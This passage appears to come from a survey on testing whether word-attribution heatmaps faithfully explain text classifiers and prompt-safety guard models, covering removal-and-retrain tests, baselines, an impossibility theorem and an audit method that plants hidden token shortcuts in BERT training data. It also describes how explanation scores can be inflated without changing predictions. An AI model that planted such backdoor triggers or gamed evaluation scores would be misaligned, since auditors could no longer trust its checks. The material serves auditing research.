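Removing "rob" and "bank" from "Tell me how to rob a bank tonight" leaves "Tell me how to a tonight". A classifier trained on whole sentences may change its output simply because the text is strange. Comparing against random deletion helps, since that also produces strange text, but attribution methods can find it hard to beat. In the deletion test on Llama 2 described in the previous section, removing words in random order did more damage than removing those that gradient×input ranked highest.

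Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

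Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this diagnosis is incomplete. For a single trained model, they say, removing part of the input is clearly what lowered its confidence. The problem is that the size of the drop depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for that token therefore depends largely on its random starting weights and the developer's settings. Every removal score for this model subtracts that arbitrary number. Similarly, two toxicity filters trained on the same comments might both give an insult a probability of 0.95, but give the masked comment 0.2 and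 0.6. The insult's comprehensiveness would be 0.75 in one filter and 0.35 in the other, although both had learned the same thing about it.

Hase and colleagues also compared several ways of removing a word, including deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or an all-zero embedding, and hiding it from the model's attention. Some methods disturbed the model less than others, but changing how the model was trained reduced the disturbance much more.

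### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They scored every pixel in the training and test images, replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If an attribution method finds the important pixels, the new networks should be less accurate than networks trained after random removal. They tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition.

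The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and no better than an edge detector. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them didn't help.

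It is odd for a method that uses the network's weights to do worse than chance. One possible reason is that the pattern of removed pixels carries information. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the outline. In text, a method might always mask the first word of harmful comments and the last word of harmless ones. A retrained filter could infer the label from the mask's position, so its accuracy would stay high and the method would score badly on ROAR, even if the original filter relied on the masked words.

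Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR can also score attributions too highly. They altered finished attribution maps using neither the model nor the data, so the changes could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR score often improved. Blurrier maps tended to score better on all three of their image datasets, and in a variant of the test called ROAD. This casts some doubt on the high scores of the two winners in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, which appeared to remove whole objects where the other methods removed scattered pixels. A text method that highlights whole phrases might gain a similar advantage, because a single missing word can often be guessed from the words next to it.

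### Redundant words

A faithful attribution can fail ROAR when the text contains redundant clues. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a classifier relies only on "great" and an attribution method correctly identifies that word. After the tester masks "great" and retrains, the new classifier can use "liked" instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the attribution fails the test.

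Madsen and colleagues' version, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% of words with the highest attributions, retrains the model, computes new attributions and repeats the process with another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which the next round masks. Masking keeps the text the same length, so the model can't use changes in length as a clue. To summarise the results, they plot accuracy against the share of masked words and measure the area between the curves for the method and for random masking.

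They tested the plain gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients on eight datasets, using an older recurrent network and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They tested attention only on the recurrent network. No method was consistently best, and each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation. Redundancy also mattered: on medical records averaging more than 2,000 tokens, where the task was to identify diabetes, the plain gradient proved faithful only under the recursive test.

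This is more relevant to safety classifiers than the results from photographs, since toxicity filters are often built on RoBERTa. But none of the eight tasks involved harmful text. Madsen and colleagues also warn that retraining large language models is difficult, which would apply to guard models with billions of parameters.

### What retraining measures

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it does so by replacing the model that the explanation was about. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, points out that ROAR's results are therefore better evidence about the key features of the dataset than about a particular model.

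This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for shortcuts. Suppose that in some training data, requests for explosives usually contain both "bomb" and "detonator", but a guard model uses only "bomb". Removing both words would remove more information about the label than removing "bomb" alone, so an attribution method that wrongly highlighted both could get a better ROAR score than one that correctly highlighted only "bomb". ROAR can show that the data contain a cue, but an auditor needs to know whether this guard model uses it.

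Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model isn't the original one. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. However, the artificial example that they use to support retraining shows how the two can differ. Each data point has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. Only 4 features are informative, because the vector a is zero for the rest. All 16 features share the noise η, and each also has its own noise ε. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a misleading sign that the removed features mattered. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until they began removing the informative features.

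But the original model does use the uninformative features. The best linear weights are proportional to

a − d · (d·a) / (‖d‖² + 0.01)

For a feature with a = 0, the second term is nonzero unless d·a is zero. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative ones. Setting them to zero disrupts the subtraction, so the original model gets worse, but a retrained model learns to cancel the noise using the 4 informative features alone. By the interventional definition of reliance, the test without retraining correctly measured what the original model relied on, while ROAR correctly measured which features a model needs.

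Safety classifiers may well learn cues of this kind. A guard model might use "Python" to offset "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?" An auditor would want to know that, even if another guard model could classify the prompt correctly without "Python".

### Training a classifier to accept masks

An alternative is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores also changed drastically, which suggests that scores for ordinary models depend heavily on how those models happen to handle missing words.

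They then gave every method the same computing budget to search for the sets of words with the best scores. Of the methods tested, which included LIME and Integrated Gradients, only their own local search algorithm consistently beat trying random sets of words.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this approach with the recursive test. It fine-tunes RoBERTa on partly masked texts, which did not reduce performance on 16 datasets. The test then masks the 10% of words with the highest attributions, recomputes the attributions on the masked text and repeats until every word is masked, using the same model throughout. At each step, a statistical check makes sure that the masked text still resembles the model's training data. An attribution method counts as faithful only if performance falls below the level for random masking.

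This is the best removal test for text because it tests the model that the attributions describe without giving it unfamiliar input. But the developer has to train the classifier this way from the start. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy of a finished guard model to accept masks would be testing the copy rather than the original. Most guard models also generate text left to right and have no mask token.

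Retraining creates a further problem for safety classifiers, because masked copies keep their original labels. "Tell me how to rob a bank tonight" might become "Tell me how to [mask] a [mask] tonight" and still be labeled "unsafe". A classifier trained on such copies learns to estimate whether the original text was harmful rather than whether the remaining words are, which could make it more likely to label innocent fragments unsafe.

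### Gaming the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can greatly raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Texts reduced to a few highlighted words, or with those words removed, look very different from complete texts, so a model can learn to recognise them and respond differently.

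A toxicity filter could classify complete comments normally but label a few isolated words "toxic" with near certainty and any comment with gaps "harmless" with near certainty. For a comment it flags at 0.96, comprehensiveness would be close to 0.96 and sufficiency about −0.04. Both scores would be almost perfect whichever words the attribution method had chosen.

Evaluating explanations with a separate model doesn't necessarily prevent inflated scores. A set of measures called EVAL-X uses an evaluator trained on incomplete inputs, but Hsia and colleagues inflated its scores arbitrarily with a method that encodes the label in which words it selects.

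Two honest developers who treat the gaps left by deleted words differently in training will get different scores for equally good explanations. Comparing the comprehensiveness of one company's guard model with that of another's therefore makes little sense. It is safer to compare several attribution methods on the same model, and these should include one that scores words at random. In the imagined filter, random words would do as well on the test as the real explanation, which would show that the test result was misleading.

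### Masking words in a prompt guard

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a safety classifier that highlights words itself. LEG is an encoder with one output that classifies the whole prompt as safe or unsafe and another that does the same for each word. The largest version has 304 million parameters, which is small for a guard model.

To get training labels for the words, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt is considered safe and why it is considered unsafe. They kept only the cases in which the model stuck to the correct label both times, and used the words it named in both answers. LEG's highlights are thus predictions of what GPT-4o-mini would highlight. LEG's prompt verdict and word labels share an encoder, but the verdict isn't computed from the word labels, so the design doesn't guarantee that the highlighted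 words are the reasons for the verdict.

Islam and Surdeanu checked this by masking the one, two or three words that LEG most confidently labelled unsafe and classifying the prompts again. The table gives the largest version's F1 scores for the unsafe class on two prompt datasets, AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that LEG flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

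| Trained on | Tested on | Full prompt | 1 word masked | 2 words masked | 3 words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.68 | 72.44 | 67.15 | 61.86 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.56 | 72.29 | 59.75 | 47.05 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |

The paper concludes that LEG's explanations are faithful. The scores fall in every case, but the test had no control that masked the same number of random words. Masking one random word would probably have lowered the score by much less than the 21.6 points in the first row, so the choice of words very likely matters. This is less clear for the last row, where masking three words lowered the score by only 10.3 points.

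The test prompts seem to explain much of the difference between the rows. The model trained on WildGuardMix lost 34.5 points on AEGIS2.0, more than three times its loss on the WildGuardMix test set. WildGuardMix contains many adversarial prompts, which probably spread the evidence of harm over more words. This problem gets worse in long conversations.

Even with a random control, removing the harmful words can also remove the harm, as with the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". One of the paper's examples is "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". Without "hack", "steal" and "data", little is left to object to, yet the test counts a changed verdict as an error because it compares the new verdict with the original prompt's label. Someone who had never seen the classifier could do well on this test by picking out the harmful words. GPT-4o-mini's own highlights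 might produce a similar fall, and comparing the two falls would show whether LEG's word scores reveal anything specific about LEG.

Islam and Surdeanu also ran LEG on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with violent words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The large model trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless prompts, while the one trained on WildGuardMix flagged only 1.6%. Yet the WildGuardMix model's F1 score fell from 81.56 to 47.05 when they masked three words in the AEGIS2.0 prompts. So a classifier can do very badly on the masking test even if it rarely flags harmless sentences that contain harmful words. To detect keyword matching, an auditor needs harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

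The paper also reports that LEG explains verdicts far better than LIME and SHAP, but the scores behind this claim measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's word labels. On AEGIS2.0, the large version of LEG scores 79.60, compared with 31.74 for LIME and 45.94 for SHAP. LEG was trained to reproduce such labels, while LIME and SHAP were applied to a different classifier that had learned only to judge whole prompts. The comparison therefore measures plausibility, and only roughly, because GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed moderately with those of a human expert who marked 50 prompts from each test set (Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). In ERASER's film review results, LIME agreed least with the annotators but had the highest comprehensiveness, which shows how misleading such a comparison can be.

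A newer guard model from the same group has the same gap. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) adapt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in internal vectors before giving a verdict and a list of unsafe phrases. They score the phrases by their agreement with LEG's training labels. They also replace the internal vectors with those from another prompt. Vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally made the model less confident in the correct verdict, and those from a prompt with the same label made it more confident. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the verdict, but it doesn't test the phrases that a moderator would read.

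### Training the gradients to land on toxic words

Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, go a step further and train a classifier so that its attributions come out right. Their models detect toxic comments in Chinese. They first train an encoder on ordinary toxic and non-toxic labels, then compute gradient-based scores and pass the highest-scoring passages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corrects them. Training then continues with a penalty on the gradients. For each pair of a toxic and a non-toxic token, one part of the penalty is

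max(0, g_non-toxic − g_toxic + 1)

where g is the length of the gradient of the log-probability at that token. The penalty disappears only when the toxic token's gradient is larger by at least 1. Another part pushes large gradients on non-toxic tokens down and small gradients on toxic tokens up.

The gradient penalty improved the maps much more than the classification. With RoBERTa, the F1 score for finding the toxic passages marked in a separate dataset was 65.15 without the penalty and 77.90 with the full method. The macro-F1 score for classification, which averages over both classes, was 83.36 without the penalty and 83.68 with it. The penalty may have led the classifier to rely on better evidence while giving mostly the same classifications, or it may have only made the maps better at showing the evidence the classifier already used.

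Mathematically, the map can change with almost no change in the classifier's output. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10. Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but a text classifier only receives the embeddings of real tokens. These are separate points, and the penalty acts on the slopes at those points, so the slopes could change without affecting the output for any text a user could write.

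Li and colleagues therefore ran a removal test. When they masked the passages extracted for each model, the ToxiTrace model's confidence fell by more than the ordinary model's. Unlike the LEG study, theirs included a random control. Masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised the ToxiTrace model's average confidence, from 0.8873 to 0.9019. Masking alone evidently doesn't make this classifier less confident, so the passages it highlights do matter to its verdicts.

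That still doesn't show that training changed what the classifier relies on. The two models highlighted different passages, and those from ToxiTrace covered more of the toxic text. Masking them removes more of the toxicity, which should make any competent classifier less confident. A fairer comparison would mask the same passages for both models. If the ordinary model lost just as much confidence, training would mainly have improved the highlighting. If the ToxiTrace model lost more, training would have made it depend more on the toxic words.

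Until someone runs that comparison, gradients from a model trained this way are weak evidence in an audit. Suppose the ordinary classifier had learned to treat the name of an ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. Gemini might leave the name out of the toxic passage, and the penalty would then reduce the name's gradient. The classifier could keep using the name without the heatmap showing it. Swapping the name for another group's and checking whether the verdict changes would reveal the problem, because that test does not use gradients.

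## Saturation, baselines and the impossibility theorem

ToxiTrace is designed to change a classifier's gradients through training. Gradients can also mislead in a classifier without this training, because they tend to be smallest on the texts it is most confident about. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem, but its scores depend on the choice of baseline and the path from the baseline to the text.

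### Saturation in a confident classifier

A function saturates when it flattens out, so that further changes to the input barely change the output. The sigmoid's slope at a probability p is p(1 − p):

| Logit | Probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

For the same logit gradient, the probability's gradient is 250 times smaller at a predicted probability of 0.999 than at 0.5. This distorts comparisons between texts, though it doesn't affect the ranking of words within a text. Suppose a developer adds up gradient×input scores over thousands of comments to find out which words a toxicity filter relies on. Words from blatantly toxic comments would contribute almost nothing to the totals, and words from borderline comments would dominate them, even if both had the same effect on the logit.

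Rounding can make this worse. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has no values between about 0.996 and 1. Software that stores a probability of 0.999 in this format rounds it to 1, and the computed slope is then exactly 0.

Using logits solves both problems but removes only the last step of the calculation. The network may saturate before that step, as in the two-cue filter, whose output stops rising once one cue is present. Transformers also normalise their final vector before computing logits from it, which limits how high a logit can go. A comment with five insults may have a logit barely higher than that of a comment with three, and the gradient for each insult may then be small.

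Integrated Gradients compensates for flat regions by including gradients from steeper parts of the path. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), which deals with toxic comments, gives this as the main reason for integrating. It still matters whether the attributions explain the logits or the probabilities. Suppose a guard model's logit difference rises steadily from −2 at the baseline to 6 at the prompt. The probability rises from 0.12 to 0.998, and 95% of that rise happens in the first 63% of the path. An explanation of the probability would therefore reflect very little of how the model responds to inputs close to the real prompt.

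### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, and suggest all-zero embeddings for text. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* calls for a baseline that produces an uncertain prediction. These criteria differ for a toxicity filter, where a probability near 0 is a confident prediction that the baseline is harmless and a probability near 0.5 favors neither class.

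A toy guard model for requests such as "kill a person" shows how much the baseline can matter. The model represents the verb by a number v, for how violent it is, and the object by a number o, for how human it is. Its logit difference is

F = 6·v·o − 2

and it flags a request when F is above 0. "Kill a person" has v = 1 and o = 1, so F = 4. If the baseline has the values v′ and o′, the Integrated Gradients scores are

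verb: 3(v − v′)(o + o′)

object: 3(o − o′)(v + v′)

The table compares four baselines. The values for the mask tokens are invented, on the assumption that a missing verb is rarely violent but a missing object is often a person.

| Baseline | v′, o′ | F at the baseline | Score of "kill" | Score of "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero embeddings | 0, 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mask tokens | 0.2, 0.6 | −1.28 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
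| "Thank a person" | 0, 1 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| "Kill a process" | 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

The scores satisfy completeness in every row, but "kill" gets anywhere from none to all of the credit. With "thank a person" as the baseline, the scores explain why the model flags killing a person but not thanking one. With "kill a process", they explain why it flags killing a person but not a process. Both explanations are correct, but a moderator who sees only the heatmap can't tell which one it shows.

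Scores measured against artificial tokens are harder to interpret than scores measured against a harmless sentence, which makes the comparison explicit. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts, is untrained and could lie close to that of a real word. If that word were "kill", a padding baseline would give "kill" a score near zero. The paper argues for using the mask token instead, because the model has learned to replace it with any word.

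Mask tokens aren't always neutral either. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's output for texts made entirely of mask tokens or padding tokens. The recommended output for a baseline is zero. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. For a single token, it was 1.36 for a mask and 1.40 for padding. A mask baseline can therefore be much less neutral for a short comment than for a long one.

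In practice, the choice of baseline may matter less than the toy model suggests. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines on a RoBERTa model that measures how goal-directed a text is. They found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely depended on the baseline, and they preferred zeros overall. These average scores could hide large differences between individual heatmaps, but they are reassuring for toxicity filters, many of which are similar encoders. Most guard models have no mask token, so a harmless sentence of the same length is a sensible baseline for them.

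### Unnatural inputs along the path

Integrated Gradients averages a model's gradients over inputs that the model never encounters in training. For example, the point halfway between an all-zero vector and the embedding of "kill" usually doesn't correspond to any word.

*Jacobian Scopes* shows how this can change a heatmap. When a small Llama 3.2 model predicted the word "liberal", the gradient of that word's logit was largest at "Columbia" earlier in the text. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave very high scores to the first few words. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their real size, the gradients were overwhelmingly concentrated at the start of the text. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. The gradients near the baseline were also large, so they dominated the average along the path.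 Further from the baseline, the highest scores often went to words such as "and".

A guard model's input usually begins with instructions, so this distortion could push much of the score onto the instructions and away from the text under review.

*Jacobian Scopes* also includes a removal test on six language models. The test replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Both attribution methods in the table used unsigned scores, and a larger number is better.

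| Model and task | Random | Integrated Gradients | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, last word of a passage | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last word of a passage | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a passage | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Integrated Gradients did much worse than gradient×input on some models and equally well on others. On the translation task with Gemma 3 4B, it beat every other method, including the paper's own. But the test removed words by setting them to zero, the same baseline Integrated Gradients used. When padding tokens replaced the removed words, its lead over gradient×input disappeared (0.42 against 0.43).

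These were general language models predicting ordinary text, but several guard models belong to the same families. The evidence for encoders is more favourable. *ICE* (2026), a study of faithfulness tests, reports strong results for Integrated Gradients on encoders, but did not test it on models with at least 7 billion parameters because the method needed too much memory.

Results from image classifiers cast doubt on whether unnatural inputs are the main problem. Some researchers use image generators to replace the straight path with a curved one that passes through more realistic pictures. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) straightened such paths while keeping their endpoints. The straight path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3 with one generator, but better in 10 and worse in 13 with another. The baseline mattered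 more than the path. Averaging Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on 7 of 9 measures.

The two problems overlap in language models because the path from a zero baseline passes through nearly empty inputs. Starting from a harmless sentence would avoid the emptiest ones, although the points in between would still not be real words. *Jacobian Scopes* tested only the zero baseline, so it does not show how much this would help.

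### "Kill a process" and "kill a person"

Even a perfect baseline and path would leave one score per word, and a single score can't show that a word's effect depends on another word. The toy guard model multiplies v and o, so "kill" counts only when the object is human. A second model adds them instead:

F = 3v + 3o − 2

| Request | Multiplying model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a person | 4 (flagged) | 4 (flagged) |
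| Kill a process | −2 | 1 (flagged) |
| Thank a person | −2 | 1 (flagged) |
| Thank a process | −2 | −2 |

As with the toy filters in the first section, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both models the same heatmap, scoring "kill" and "person" 3 each. But one model crudely tracks the meaning of the request, while the other blocks every mention of killing.

We can tell the two models apart by adding the first and last outputs in each column and subtracting the middle two. This gives 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6 for the multiplying model and 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0 for the adding model. The result measures the interaction, the part of the output that neither word produces alone.

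A complete method has to divide that part between the words, and there is no single right way to do it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. They call the choice somewhat subjective. Kavak and Wachinger show that the path matters only because of interactions. If a model just adds up separate effects, every path between the same endpoints gives the same scores.

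One remedy is to score groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes a network that bases its predictions on scored groups. In the toy example, one score for "kill … person" would be more informative than a separate score for each word.

### The impossibility theorem

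Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a user knows only that a classifier is a moderately complex neural network, using a feature's Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores to predict how the output would respond to a change in that feature isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however the user interprets the scores.

The theorem has four conditions:

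- The attribution method is complete. If there are several baselines, completeness refers to the model's average output across them.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in whatever way the user wants to test near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero, can represent any function made of straight pieces.
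- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Let feature j have the value xⱼ, and let g₀ and g₁ be two ways the output might behave as the feature varies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. For example, g₀ might be flat and g₁ might rise. The user looks at the scores and decides between g₀ and g₁ by any rule, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of correctly choosing g₀ across all models that behave like g₀, and sensitivity is the equivalent for g₁. The theorem states that

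specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A filter with one feature shows why. The feature, x, measures how violent a word is, and it equals 0 at the baseline and 1 in the prompt. The table gives the logits of three possible filters, which change linearly between the points shown.

| Filter | x = 0 (baseline) | x = 0.8 | x = 1 (prompt) | x = 1.2 | Score |
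|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution score to equal the logit at x = 1 minus the logit at x = 0, which is 1 for all three filters. But a slightly milder word, at x = 0.8, would get past only the rising filter, and a slightly more violent one, at x = 1.2, would get past only the falling filter.

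The score can also change while the behaviour near the prompt stays the same. If the rising filter's logit at the baseline were 1 instead of 0, the word's score would be 0, although the milder word would still reverse the verdict. A score of zero therefore doesn't imply that removing or altering the word would probably make little difference, although *HCDIR* (2023), a paper on detecting hate speech, interprets it that way when using Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a function like these for each feature of interest and add the functions together. Linearity ensures that the functions don't affect each other's scores.

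### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed for every model in a class, so it doesn't show that heatmaps are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. They prove that for random curves of the form axⁿ − x, under certain conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

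They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They tested how well the attribution scores predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

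The theorem assumes that a feature can vary continuously, but in text a user can only replace one word with another. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof carries over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The theorem also doesn't cover deletion, if deleting a word means setting it to the baseline. In the three filters above, deleting a word this way lowers the logit by exactly its attribution score. This no longer holds once words interact, as the two-cue filter showed.

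*Sum-of-Parts* objects that it is unsurprising if simple scores fail to capture highly complex functions. But the counterexamples don't have to be complex, since each of the three filters consists of two straight lines.

A more serious limit is that developers don't pick models at random from a rich class. Training might favour functions on which the scores work better, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much a user would need to know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down the labels the model could give to other inputs. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree, and seeing explanations for several inputs doesn't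 solve the problem.

Plain gradients have the advantage of revealing the effect of a sufficiently small change, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove. Günther and colleagues show that they are also informative about larger changes if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. For example, if a function of one variable has a slope of 2 at the input and a curvature of at most 1, lowering the input by 0.5 must lower the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. An auditor rarely has such a bound for a guard model.

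### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes for one such question: does the output change by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ above the current value? If the model's slope never exceeds L, then n random queries detect the change with a probability of at least

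1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Querying the model never detects a change that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a change in one feature. If ten features can change together, a 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries, and with twenty features it takes more than 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no other way of choosing queries does much better.

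Direct queries are therefore practical for narrow questions. To check whether a guard model flags "kill" regardless of what is being killed, an auditor could write 500 harmless requests such as "kill a process", replace "kill" with "stop" in each and compare the verdicts. This takes 1,000 runs and requires neither a baseline nor a path, but the auditor must already suspect that the model relies on "kill".

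## Planted shortcuts in text and image classifiers

Heatmaps are supposed to show auditors which words to suspect. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what the classifier relies on, and checking whether the heatmap highlights it.

### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol. They applied it to two sets of film reviews and to the Wikipedia comments, using BERT and an LSTM, the older kind of recurrent network. For the comments, it works like this:

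1. Choose the kind of shortcut to plant.
2. Copy randomly chosen comments, insert the planted tokens at random positions and set each label to whatever the tokens dictate, regardless of what the comment says. Add these copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every comment contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary comments.
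4. Run both models on the planted test set. The first should get nearly everything right and the second should do no better than guessing.
5. Score the words in the planted test set with each attribution method, using the first model.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

The planted tokens, such as #0 and #1, are new to the vocabulary, so no original comment contains them. Bastings and colleagues used them to build three kinds of shortcut:

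- **Single token:** #0 makes the comment harmless and #1 makes it toxic.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a third planted token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself and the order matters. To make the models learn the combination, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

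The models learned the shortcuts almost perfectly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on the planted test sets across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50% on these sets, so nothing else in the texts predicted the planted labels. However, when a toxic comment contains #1, either the token or the rest of the comment could lead the model to classify it as toxic. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

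Planting the shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments by only 0.2 points on average, from 93.2%. But a model that labeled every comment harmless would get about 91% right, so the small drop is weak evidence that the classifier still used the rest of the comment.

### Results on toxic comments

For each test, the tables give precision, with mean rank in brackets. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that are planted tokens, counting only the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best possible value is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Integrated Gradients results are for the logit unless marked otherwise.

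| Method on BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.41 (48) | 0.45 (70) | 0.44 (72) |
| Gradient×input | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.69 (4) | 0.50 (63) | 0.47 (40) |
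| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, probability | 0.27 (31) | 0.27 (64) | 0.29 (50) |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 (3) | 0.46 (92) | 0.18 (31) |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.67 (6) | 0.54 (82) | 0.51 (28) |
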